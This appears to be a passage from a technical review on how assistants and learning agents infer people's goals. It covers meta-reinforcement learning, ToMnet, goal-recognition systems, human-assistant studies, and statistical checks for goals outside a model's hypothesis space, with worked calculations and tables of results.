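A new layout changes where the agent can walk, so it resembles a change of dynamics. The other two change what earns the reward. The rules for how objects combine stay the same in all three.

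Seth and colleagues trained agents on one set of tasks, then switched them to new tasks that differed along a single axis: walls, objects, or topology. On all three axes, success dropped less at the switch when the first set was more varied. Only variety in topology also led agents to improve on the first set after training on the second. A likely reason is that an agent can reuse the same order of steps with new walls or objects, but each new topology requires a different order. In a second environment with continuous movement, success fell by about 0.95 at the switch when the agent had trained on one object assignment, and by about 0.5 when it had trained on 1,000.

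The negative finding came from longer sequences, in which agents trained on ten sets of tasks in turn, each with $n$ layouts and $n$ topologies, and updated their parameters throughout. With $n = 16$, success at the end of each set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With $n = 256$, agents began each new set about as well as they had finished the last, but then hardly improved, going from 0.79 on the third set to 0.81 on the tenth. Over the same period, their success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice on it. They were still learning what all the sets had in common, which hindered them from learning what was particular to each.

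Neither larger networks nor a transformer removed the plateau. Three established remedies for continual learning, including replaying old tasks, also failed. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, an unrelated physics simulation. Seth and colleagues tried the network changes and remedies one at a time, so a combination might still work. Most of the results on long sequences come from only three training runs.

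Banyan agents know which object to make, so the study measures how well they pursue new goals, not how well they recognize them. It supports the idea that variety helps with new goals made of familiar parts. It also suggests that after very broad training, an assistant that keeps training on its users might start well with a new household but then be slow to learn what is unusual about it. Nobody has tested this with goal inference.

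### Language-model agents

In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models use in-context learning to adapt from one task to the next. An agent plays ten games in a row that share a hidden regularity. In one sequence, it must guess a number between 1 and 1,000, and the answer is always 592, 781 or 926. A good player would notice the repetition after a few games and try those three numbers first. The rules stay the same, so the regularity concerns which choices earn the reward.

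GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, often failed to do this. They tended to start each game afresh with a binary search. When the prompt hinted at a pattern, they sometimes found it but didn't use it. In one run, Gemini wrote that the nine previous answers lay between 1461 and 2278, but then guessed 5365 first. A full description of the pattern sometimes led to worse play than a vaguer one, because the models applied the pattern too rigidly.

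Mittal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning on whole sequences of games, so that information gained early could pay off later. On regularities held out of training, it earned on average 26 percent more than the same model trained on single games and 55 percent more than the untrained model. For a harder test, they trained on three games and tested on a fourth. The table gives the total reward over ten rounds:

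| Game | No training | Trained on the other three games | Trained on all four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Secretary (when to stop searching) | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

Training on other games produced 2 to 25 percent of the improvement that came from including the game itself. Even these figures may overstate how well the skill of learning across games transfers. In number guessing, the model trained on the other three games earned 9 percent less in the last round than in the first, so improvement over the rounds can't explain its higher total. Pretraining exposes a model to far more kinds of goals than any simulator contains, yet this extra training still helped mostly with the games it covered.

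An uneven mix of tasks can also teach an agent to ignore the evidence. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which trains language-model agents to adapt to their surroundings, analyzes a minimal case with two situations that require different actions. If the two are about equally common in training, a standard learning algorithm provably learns a policy that responds to the situation. If one is too common, the policy develops an overall bias toward that situation's action and generalizes poorly. Similarly, an assistant trained mostly on people who want coffee might lean toward coffee even after someone has reached for the tea.

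### When nobody supplies a reward

A trained goal-inference network usually has fixed parameters, so it adapts the way an encoder does. The warnings about encoders therefore apply to it quite directly, but most of the remedies don't because they need reward data. Beck and colleagues explain that a meta-RL agent isn't given its task's reward function, so its observations have to include the rewards it receives. Low rewards can then indicate that the agent is wrong, but an assistant never gets this signal from watching someone cross a room.

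The effect on MIER is easy to work out. For each step of experience, MIER adjusts the context $\phi$ to reduce

$$-\log \hat p(r \mid s,a;\phi) - \log \hat p(s' \mid s,a;\phi),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. If people differ only in their goals, the second term is the same for everyone. Without rewards the first term disappears, nothing that remains depends on $\phi$, and the gradient is zero. DiAMetR would have no way to rank its policies, and RL³ could not compute its value estimates.

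Changes in dynamics differ from changes in goals because they directly affect the states a learner observes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) trains a single racing policy that infers a vehicle's hidden properties from past states and actions alone, and tests it on 100 vehicles it did not train on. A car's slow response to steering is visible in those states, whereas inferring a person's goal from their actions also requires a model of how the person behaves. Success with unfamiliar dynamics is therefore weak evidence that a learner can recognize unfamiliar goals.

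Without a reward, an assistant could instead predict each of the person's choices and use gradient descent to reduce its prediction error. If it gives red a probability of 90 percent, its log loss is 2.3 each time the person goes to a blue object, compared with 0.1 for a red one. Adjusting a context that encodes only color preference could not remove this error, but adjusting all the parameters might eventually make the predictions depend on distance. None of the meta-RL experiments above tried this. It would also improve the assistant's forecast of behavior, which is not the same as identifying the person's goal. A good forecast is enough to fetch the right object for someone who takes the nearest one, but it would lead the assistant to bring another cigarette to a smoker who wants to quit.

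An assistant that acts can get feedback, since people complain or undo what they didn't want. The methods above would need a lot of it. DiAMetR's 250 rounds amount to 500 attempts in the ant task, and MIER's smallest batch contains 200 scored steps. The language-model agents used far less, adapting over ten games. Mittal and colleagues also found that training with only a success or failure signal after each game transferred better to other conditions than training that always revealed the right answer. In a further number-guessing test, one agent played the early games and another took over with the full record. Training on sequences helped mostly by improving how agents used the record, and less by improving the evidence they gathered. That is somewhat encouraging for an assistant that can't choose what it sees, although the record in those games showed which guesses had been right.

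## Experiments with networks that infer other agents' goals

A network that watches another agent act has no reward to correct it, so it can rely only on its training and the behavior it observes. Since 2018, researchers have built several such networks and tested them on agents or tasks held out of training. Held-out tests vary widely, from a familiar goal in a new room to an object that no training task contained.

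### Agents from a different population

ToMnet watches artificial agents move around small grid worlds and predicts what each of them will do. It consists of three networks that train together:

- The *character net* reads an agent's past episodes one at a time and adds up the results to form a summary of that agent.
- The *mental state net* combines this summary with the agent's steps so far in the current episode.
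- The *prediction net* takes both summaries and the current state. It predicts the agent's next action, the object the agent will end up taking, and the squares it will visit on the way.

ToMnet never sees an agent's reward function, and nothing in its training requires it to represent one.

In their first experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that had no goals. Each agent chose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities, whatever its surroundings. The team drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets how evenly an agent spreads its choices. Nearly every agent repeats a single action when $\alpha = 0.01$, while most agents mix all five when $\alpha = 3$. The team trained a separate observer on 1,000 agents from each of these two populations, then tested each observer on both.

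Each observer made better predictions about new agents from its own population, and its predictions approximated exact Bayesian inference. If an agent has taken $n$ actions, $n_a$ of them action $a$, the exact probability that it takes $a$ next is

$$\frac{n_a + \alpha}{n + 5\alpha}.$$

After a single step to the left, the formula gives a 96 percent probability of another step left in the repetitive population and 25 percent in the mixed one. An observer trained on repetitive agents is therefore far too confident about a mixed agent at first. The formula also implies that this overconfidence shrinks quickly, since after ten actions, three of them to the left, the two priors give 30 and 24 percent.

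Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained an observer on both populations together. It learned to infer which population an agent came from and to adjust its predictions accordingly. When the two populations are equally common, an agent's first action gives no evidence about its population, since all five actions are equally likely in both. A second action that repeats the first favors the repetitive population by about 4 to 1, and a different second action favors the mixed population by about 20 to 1.

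The mixture worked because training included both populations. The test across populations was also milder than it may seem, because either value of $\alpha$ can produce any set of action probabilities. The populations differed in how common each habit was, so of the three kinds of novelty, this test most closely matches a new goal that is inside the trained range but was rare in training.

### Agents that go to the nearest object

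Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave the agents goals. Each room contained four objects, and each agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for the object it took. For most agents, one object was worth far more than the others. Each step reduced the reward by 0.01, and the agents planned optimally. ToMnet used an agent's behavior in some rooms to predict its behavior in another. The test agents came from the same distribution as the training agents, so any new goals were still within the trained range.

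In a further version, the team raised the penalty for each step to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents. An object worth 1 can justify a detour of nearly 100 steps at the ordinary penalty, but not even two steps at the higher one. The agents with the higher penalty generally took the closest object, much like the person in the running example who wants the nearest object.

ToMnet learned to distinguish the two groups of agents after observing a single trip. When an agent had walked past closer objects to reach a distant one, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object wherever it started in the next room. When an agent had taken the closest object, ToMnet predicted, less confidently, that it would generally take a nearby object again.

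A short calculation shows why caution is right. Suppose an ordinary agent always walks to its favorite object, which is the nearest of the four in a quarter of rooms. After one trip to the nearest object, the probability that the agent is one of those that avoid walking is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.25} = 0.5.$$

If the training family had contained only ordinary agents, the prior would be zero instead of 0.2, and the answer would also be zero. The same trip would then look like nearly conclusive evidence of a favorite.

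An encoder can therefore learn to track distance when distance affects what some training agents do. Training included both the agents that avoid walking and those that don't, so the experiment doesn't show what ToMnet would have inferred about the first group if it had trained only on the second.

ToMnet can also learn how agents with false beliefs pursue their goals. In another experiment, objects occasionally swapped places while an agent was looking elsewhere, and the agent then headed for the spot where its favorite object used to be. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that ToMnet learned to predict this behavior. The training data included such swaps, and the agents in the test had the same four possible favorites as those in training.

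### Updating a reward to fit a demonstration

ToMnet's parameters stay fixed when it observes a new agent. A network can also adapt by gradient descent, with a loss computed from the agent's behavior when no reward is given. Xu and colleagues assume that a demonstrator follows a path with probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the total reward along the path. Given a few demonstrations, their method adjusts a reward network to make those paths more likely. Each step raises the reward of places that the demonstrator visited more often than the current reward predicts, and lowers the reward of places visited less often. The network's starting parameters come from training on many tasks, as in MAML.

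In Xu and colleagues' first environment, the network receives a picture of a landscape containing three small images, called sprites. One sprite is the target and the other two are obstacles, and the demonstrator also prefers some kinds of ground to others. There are 100 sprites, which give 161,700 possible sets of three. After each demonstration, the researchers rearranged the sprites and checked whether acting on the inferred reward still led to the target.

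One test used new combinations of sprites from training, which are new goals inside the trained range. Another used sprites that no training task had contained, so its goals depended on a new feature, the appearance of those sprites. The goals were otherwise familiar, because the demonstrator still wanted to reach one object and avoid two others.

The method did well in both tests with fewer than ten demonstrations. The next-best method, which learned each reward from scratch, needed about 20 to match it. Xu and colleagues also trained two networks that, like ToMnet, took the demonstrations as input rather than updating their parameters on them. These networks did well in the landscape where the demonstration took place but poorly once the sprites had moved.

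That comparison fits the argument that a gradient step can correct a learner where a fixed encoder can't, but it is weak evidence about new features in particular. The fixed networks also failed on new combinations of familiar sprites, so unfamiliar sprites can't explain the failure. The gradient method is also much slower than amortized inference because it solves a planning problem at every step.

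The second environment was a set of simulated houses, seen in the first person. In some tasks the agent had to go to an object or a room, and in others it had to pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which acting on the inferred reward succeeded after five demonstrations:

| Reward network | Go to a target, familiar houses | Carry an object, familiar houses | Go to a target, new houses | Carry an object, new houses |
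|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on many tasks, before adapting | 35.3 | 6.0 | 34.6 | 4.3 |
| Learned from scratch | 87.9 | 42.4 | 89.9 | 48.1 |
| Trained on many tasks, after adapting | 90.7 | 52.3 | 91.0 | 56.3 |

Experience with other tasks helped most with carrying, the harder task. It also helped in new houses, but a new house changes a person's surroundings, not the kind of thing the person wants. The test tasks in familiar houses paired objects and locations in new ways, so they were again new goals within the trained range.

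PEMIRL, another method from 2019, encodes a demonstration as a short list of numbers that a reward network takes as input. Its test goals come from the same distribution as its training goals, so its results are also about new goals within the range it was trained on.

### Learning from behavior that doesn't reach the goal

Methods like these learn from people who are good at getting what they want, but Schwarzer and colleagues designed Supervised Reward Inference for people who pursue their goals poorly or only hint at them. The network learns to use a few recordings of behavior from each training task to predict the rewards of a separate set of labeled states. These states don't have to appear in the recordings.

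The network encodes a new person's behavior once and can then estimate the reward of any state. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses those estimates to train a policy.

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or carry an object to one. Schwarzer and colleagues drew the target points for both training and testing at random from the same box, so the test goals could be new points but never fell outside the trained range. They varied the demonstrators' behavior much more. In the hardest version, the demonstrator's hand circled the target's reflection through the center of the box.

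The score is 1 if the hand or object is at the target and 0 if it is no closer than when it started, averaged over time. With 10,000 labeled states per task, the results on these circling demonstrations were as follows:

| Number of training tasks | Reach a point | Carry an object |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 0.96 | 0.90 |

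With 80 tasks and only 100 labels for each, the scores fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for carrying. In a separate test, the demonstrator gestured toward the object's intended destination without touching the object. After 1,280 training tasks, the method scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a policy trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less because copying the gesture does not move the object.

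A different kind of demonstrator could easily mislead this network. The box is symmetric about its center, so the mirror image of every point is also in the box. Someone who circles the point they want moves just like a training demonstrator who wants the opposite point, so a network trained on mirrored demonstrations would send the arm to the opposite point. This is an error about how people act on their goals, and it could happen even though the person's goal is in the training family.

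Schwarzer and colleagues also tried a version that predicts the target's coordinates directly and leaves the movement to a hand-written controller. With 80 training tasks, it scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.76 on carrying, compared with 0.81 and 0.50 for the version that predicts rewards. They attribute the difference to small errors in the learned rewards, which reinforcement learning can exploit. Assuming that every goal is a point greatly reduces the data needed, but the network can then output only three coordinates, even if someone wants the arm to move gently.

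The version that predicts rewards is less constrained. On an older benchmark, it recovered rewards spread over seven squares of a grid from short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident demonstrators, among others. Its average score was higher than that of the earlier methods in the comparison, which model the demonstrator explicitly. Here too, the training and test tasks came from the same generator. None of these experiments tests what the network infers from someone whose goals are of a different kind from those in training.

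### Choosing from a list of possible goals

Research on *goal recognition* makes the problem easier by giving the system a list of candidate goals. The system watches part of someone's behavior and picks the candidate that explains it best. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that infers which dish from a recipe book someone is cooking. Older methods may need hours of training when a new recipe is added to the book, and recent work tries to shorten that training.

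GRAML learns to compare recordings. It feeds two recordings through identical recurrent networks, which turn them into lists of numbers $v$ and $v'$, and computes

$$\text{similarity} = e^{-\sum_i |v_i - v'_i|}.$$

GRAML trains a network to score the similarity of two recordings of behavior, pushing the score toward 1 when both lead to the same goal and toward 0 when they don't. To add a new goal, someone supplies at least one example of behavior that leads to it, or a planner or trained policy generates one. GRAML then assigns each new recording to the goal whose examples are most similar to it on average.

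Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML with lists of three to nine goals, usually different locations from those in training. Random guessing among five goals would be right 20 percent of the time. The table gives GRAML's accuracy when it saw the first 30 percent of a recording, 30 percent of the steps at random, or the whole recording:

| Environment | First 30 percent | Random 30 percent | Whole recording |
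|---|---|---|---|
| Grid mazes | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Continuous mazes | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Parking a car | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Robot arm | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The first column matters most for an assistant, which has to help before the person has finished. Early steps are often ambiguous because paths to different goals start the same way. On whole recordings, comparison methods that use policies trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.90, 0.84, 0.71 and 0.95. GRAML's main advantage is speed. In the parking task, it adapted to a new list in 36 seconds, while one older method needed ten hours to train on five goals.

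Accuracy in the parking task rose with the number of training goals and fell with the number of candidate goals. Shamir and Mirsky warn that GRAML may fail to recognize goals in a region of the environment that training leaves out, and they advise choosing training goals that cover the space. Most of their test goals are therefore best described as new goals inside the trained range.

*General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky, 2026) presents AURA, an approach that compares a person's actions with what a trained policy would do. One version trains a single policy that can pursue any target position in an environment, then picks from a list of candidates the target for which the policy would act most like the person. With a robot arm and four candidates, this version identified every target after seeing 10 percent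 of the steps, even when many of the demonstrator's actions were random. The targets came from the same continuous space as those in training, so they too were new but within the trained range.

The other version uses MAML to find a good starting policy and then fine-tunes a copy for each candidate. Elhadad and colleagues trained it on mazes between 6 by 6 and 9 by 9 squares and tested it on one of 11 by 11. The larger maze allows targets farther away than any in training, which makes this a test of a known kind of goal with a parameter outside the trained range. The scores below are F-scores, which combine missed goals and false identifications and equal 1 when there are no errors:

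| Share of the steps observed | AURA, 500 rounds of fine-tuning | Policies trained from scratch, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 3 percent | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The figures are the same for lists of two and three candidates, and each is based on only ten recognition problems. The fine-tuning also used each candidate's reward function, so the system had an exact definition of each possible goal and only had to identify which one the person was pursuing. This is much easier than using behavior alone to infer a goal outside the trained range.

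In Bayesian terms, the list is the support of the prior, and these systems let someone replace it after training. A family could add "wants the nearest object" to a household robot's list. Whether this would work depends on how the system represents candidates. Suppose the family gives GRAML a recording of someone walking to the nearest object, which happens to be red. If the network has trained only on goals defined by color, it has learned to treat all walks to red objects as alike, so it may not distinguish the new example from "wants red". AURA's fine-tuned version could avoid this because it would train a policy to go to the nearest object and compare the person's actions with that policy's. It would need a reward function for this goal, and the policy would have to be able to observe distance.

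Both systems return the best match from their list even if the person's goal isn't on it. A list suits a recipe book or a hospital ward with a fixed set of procedures better than it suits a home, because people at home rarely announce a new preference before acting on it.

### Assistants that people have used

All the demonstrators so far were artificial. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained an assistant with an artificial partner and then replaced the partner with people. The two players had ten moves to collect fruit from a 5-by-5 grid containing ten pieces. Only the partner knew whether to collect lemons or plums, so the assistant had to infer the right fruit from its partner's movements. The players gained a point for each correct piece and lost one for each wrong piece.

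Training included both fruits, and the test games differed only in where the fruit lay. The goals were therefore not new at all. What was new was that people were pursuing them. Ten participants each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without:

| Players | Average score |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 3.8 |
| Person and assistant | 4.2 |
| Artificial partner and assistant | 4.6 |
| Person and assistant, without the games where it collected the wrong fruit | 4.7 |

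In 12 percent of the games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Excluding those games closed the gap between its scores with people and with the artificial partner, so it could coordinate with people but sometimes misread what they wanted. The averages imply a score of roughly half a point in the misread games, compared with 3.8 when people played alone. That is a loss of about 3.3 points, while a correct inference added about 0.9. The assistant would therefore stop improving people's average score if it misread them in about one game in five.

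Woodward and colleagues suspect that the assistants had adapted too closely to their training partners. In an earlier experiment, the partner paid a penalty for moving, and the assistant learned to infer the right object partly from the partner standing still. In another, each pair of agents settled on its own direction for the first move. A person doesn't know these conventions, so an assistant can misunderstand even a goal it has trained on extensively. Woodward and colleagues propose training each assistant with many different partners.

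*AssistanceZero* describes an assistant for a building game based on Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each goal is a target arrangement of blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. The person and the assistant both earn a point for each action that brings the structure closer to the target and lose one for each action that takes it further away. The assistant's network predicts the reward and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses both predictions to choose what to build.

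The team divided an existing collection of houses into training and test sets and used them as building targets. On the test houses, a simulated builder working alone completed 71 percent of the structure with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the builder used 158 actions and the pair completed 80 percent. Assistants trained with a standard reinforcement learning method were much less successful. The assistant trained with the method's basic form contributed nothing, apparently because most of its early attempts to place a block were wrong and it learned to build very little.

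The team then tested the assistant with real people, who again built houses that were not in the training set. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it. They rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as a human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

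These houses are new goals inside the trained range, made largely of familiar parts such as walls, roofs and foundations. The $10^{400}$ figure is the number of targets the game can represent, but training used only a collection of houses, so the results don't show how well the assistant would do with a bridge or a statue. The assistant can also give some help, such as digging a foundation, without knowing much about the house. The drop in the number of actions therefore measures the assistant's overall usefulness, not just how well it recognizes the goal.

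The reward also limits which goals the assistant can attribute to a person. Because the reward counts blocks, it can't represent a player's wish to build the roof personally. The assistant treats such a player as someone who just wants a roof, so it counts finishing the roof quickly as helpful.

### The experiment nobody in this group ran

None of these studies trained a network on one kind of goal and then recorded what it inferred from someone with a different kind of goal. Xu and colleagues came closest by using unfamiliar sprites, but their demonstrator still wanted to reach one object and avoid the rest. In AURA's larger maze, some targets were beyond the trained range, but the system received those targets as candidates.

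A direct test would be fairly simple with ToMnet's setup. One observer would train only on agents with a favorite object, and another on a population that also included agents that go to the nearest object. Both would then watch an agent of the second kind. In rooms where the same object was always nearest, the agent's behavior would look ordinary, so any difference between the observers would come from the goals they had trained on. Later rooms, with a different object nearest, would show whether the first observer kept making confident wrong predictions, became uncertain, or began to predict correctly. Under exact inference, it could never infer the right explanation, but the regression experiments show that trained networks sometimes do better than exact inference. The test would have to vary the breadth of the training goals to find out when that happens here.

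In the studies with people, the experimenters told participants which fruit to collect or which house to build. The studies tested whether an assistant could understand how real people pursue assigned goals. They provide no evidence about goals the participants would have chosen themselves.

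## Robot studies and statistical checks for goals that no hypothesis explains

The people who collected fruit or built houses with an assistant had goals much like those the assistant had trained on. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studied the opposite case, in which people pushed a robot arm for reasons the robot could not represent. The robot inferred weights for a list of features written by an engineer, rather than training on simulated people. A short list of features limits a learner much as a family of training goals does, and an experimenter can delete a feature and see what the robot learns instead.

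### Pushing a robot for a reason it can't represent

The arm carries a cup along a path that minimizes a weighted sum of features. These features include the cup's distance from the table but not its distance from people. Suppose the arm passes too close to someone, who pushes it away. The push also lowers the arm a little, so the robot infers that the person wants the cup nearer the table. The arm then moves too low and still passes too close to the person.

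The error comes from the standard learning rule. Let $\Phi_{\text{plan}}$ be the total feature values along the planned path and $\Phi_{\text{push}}$ the values along the path that the push suggests. The robot changes its weights to

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,(\Phi_{\text{push}} - \Phi_{\text{plan}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The weights here represent costs, so a push that reduces the distance to the table makes distance from the table more costly. Any push that alters a known feature changes that feature's weight, whatever the person meant by it.

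Bobu and colleagues' remedy relies on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down. If the person pushes mostly sideways, a much gentler push could have lowered the cup by the same amount, so the lowering was probably a side effect. The robot therefore works out the weakest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features as much as the actual push $u$ did, and computes

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)},$$

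where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push. Take $k = 7$ and a push with a squared size of 10. If the weakest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, $\hat\beta$ is 3.5. If a squared size of 1 would have been enough, $\hat\beta$ is about 0.4, and the robot should doubt that it knows what the push was about.

To find out which values of $\hat\beta$ to expect, the team asked 12 people to push the arm once to change the cup's height, its tilt or its distance from them. The robot did not learn from these pushes. The team then recomputed $\hat\beta$ as if the robot had known only some of the features. The values were near zero for pushes aimed at an unknown feature and significantly higher for pushes aimed at a known one. Pushes aimed at an unknown feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false. The new rule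 multiplies the standard step by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how likely a known feature is to explain the push.

Twelve people then taught the robot while it was learning. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each person used both learning rules in random order, without knowing how either worked. The main measure was the difference in feature values between the path the robot took and the path it should have taken.

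When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the gap was significantly smaller with the new rule ($p = 0.001$). When the robot had the feature, the two rules did equally well ($p = 0.9991$). Participants also reported significantly less unwanted learning with the new rule ($p = 0.0046$). They did not report a significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted, which makes sense because the rule stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it the missing feature.

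The study had only twelve participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. The experimenters also showed everyone the path to teach, so the goals were again assigned.

### Estimating confidence together with the goal

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to complete demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm from start to finish. They assume that a person with weights $\theta$ produces path $x$ with probability

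$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(x')}}.$$

Here $\beta$ plays the same role as Ramachandran and Amir's $\alpha$, so when it is zero, every path is equally likely whatever the goal. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it jointly with the goal and use it to measure the robot's confidence in its own explanation. If some goal explains the path well, the posterior favors that goal and a high $\beta$, but if none does, it favors low values of $\beta$ and spreads over all the goals.

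Doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the team scaled every weight vector to length one. Otherwise, comparing $\beta$ across goals would be meaningless.

In the experiments, the robot knew three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table, and its distance from a laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to the table under each of four conditions:

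| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal with high confidence, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No particular goal, with very low confidence |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, "avoid the laptop" with high confidence |
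| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from one demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

In the third condition, the robot inferred the wrong goal from some demonstrations, and the confidence measure did not detect the error. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so avoiding the laptop, a goal on the robot's list, explained them well. Other people took a shorter path that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave low confidence. With all 12 demonstrations together, the robot still favored the laptop goal, but with less confidence than when people really were avoiding the laptop.

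The fourth condition produced the opposite error. The best path for this feature drops to the table immediately and stays close to it, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a goal on the list looked as if it might be missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people act.

A few clumsy demonstrations can also sharply lower the confidence value, $\beta$. In the laptop condition, one good demonstration gave a $\beta$ of 100, but all 12 together gave a value near 1 because two people came too close to the laptop. No fixed value of $\beta$ marks a missing goal, so the team advises using simulated paths to choose a threshold for each task.

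### A fit test and a catch-all goal

The assistant that knows only "wants red" and "wants blue" can use the same idea. Suppose a person who wants red chooses it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. A slip rate of 10 percent corresponds to a $\beta$ of 2.2. The 12 red and 8 blue choices lower the estimate to 0.4. Bobu and colleagues would take this low value as a reason to doubt the list of goals rather than as a sign of poor self-control.

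A *fit test* measures how unlikely the observed behavior would be if the person had the leading goal. The posterior doesn't show this. For example, if the person wanted red and chose another color by mistake 10 percent of the time, the probability of 12 or fewer red choices in 20 would be about 0.0004.

The assistant could also include a *catch-all goal*, which stands for everything not on the list. Suppose the catch-all predicts each color with probability 0.5, which is what $\beta = 0$ would give, and has a prior of 1 percent. "Wants red" and "wants blue" share the other 99 percent equally. After the 20 choices, the relevant products of prior and likelihood are

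$$0.495 \times 0.9^{12} \times 0.1^{8} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-9} \quad\text{(red)}$$

and

$$0.01 \times 0.5^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-9} \quad\text{(catch-all)}.$$

The product for blue is negligible, so the catch-all ends at about 87 percent.

This result depends on how often the nearest object happened to be red. The table shows what would happen in other homes, where the same person still takes whatever is nearest:

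| Red choices out of 20 | Probability of so few if the person wants red | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0004 | 87 percent |
| 14 | 0.01 | 8 percent |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.1 percent |
| 18 | 0.61 | about 0.001 percent |

A red choice favors "wants red" over the catch-all by a factor of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and a blue choice favors the catch-all by a factor of 5. These effects balance when 73 percent of the choices are red. Above that level, more evidence makes the catch-all less probable, although "wants red" is still false. A fit test can do better with enough data. The probability that someone who wants red would choose it 80 times or fewer in 100 is only 0.002, so the test would flag the poor fit at 80 red choices, while the catch-all never would.

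With 18 red choices in 20, neither method detects a problem, because the count is exactly what "wants red" predicts. The evidence is that the person chose blue only in the two rooms where the blue object was nearer. If slips happened at random, the probability of two slips falling in exactly those rooms would be 1 in 190. But to find this pattern, someone would have to think of comparing the slips with the distances.

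Even when the catch-all beats the other hypotheses, the assistant learns little about the person from it. It would do just as well if the person chose at random, or wanted red in the morning and blue at night. It predicts the next choice no better than a coin flip and gives the assistant no goal to plan for. It is useful as a warning that keeps the assistant from becoming certain that the person wants red.

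### Checking a trained network

The same checks need some adjustment for amortized inference, because the network outputs only a posterior, not the likelihood of the behavior under each goal. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, examine the network's internal summary of the data. They warn that checks based on the posterior are unreliable, because it can look normal even when the simulator the network was trained on is wrong.

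Their method adds a term to the training loss that makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard bell-shaped distribution. In use, they compare the summaries $y$ of real data with the summaries $z$ of simulated data by computing the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,y)].$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how close two summaries are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs. The result is zero if the two distributions match. To set a threshold, the team computes the same quantity for many new batches of simulated data and flags real data that score higher than 95 percent of those batches.

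One of their experiments uses a model of how people make quick decisions between two options. The team trained a network to infer properties such as a person's caution from reaction times. They then replaced 10 percent of the reaction times with very fast guesses, very slow responses or both. They also ran a slower, reliable sampling method on the same data to see how far the network's posterior was from the correct one:

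| Reaction times | Error in the network's posterior | Discrepancy between summaries |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10 percent slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| 10 percent fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| 10 percent fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The discrepancy rose with the error here, but in another experiment a large error came with a small discrepancy. A network that had learned to infer handwriting style from the digits 0 to 4 was tested on more extreme styles, which are roughly analogous to a parameter outside the trained range, and on the digits 5 to 9, which are roughly analogous to a new kind of goal. The summaries differed far more for new digits than for extreme styles. When the network also received the digit's label, extreme styles raised the discrepancy only from 0.03 to 0.17, while the error rose from 0.12 to 0.90. New digits gave discrepancies of 2.0 to 2.6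 with errors between 0.69 and 1.22.

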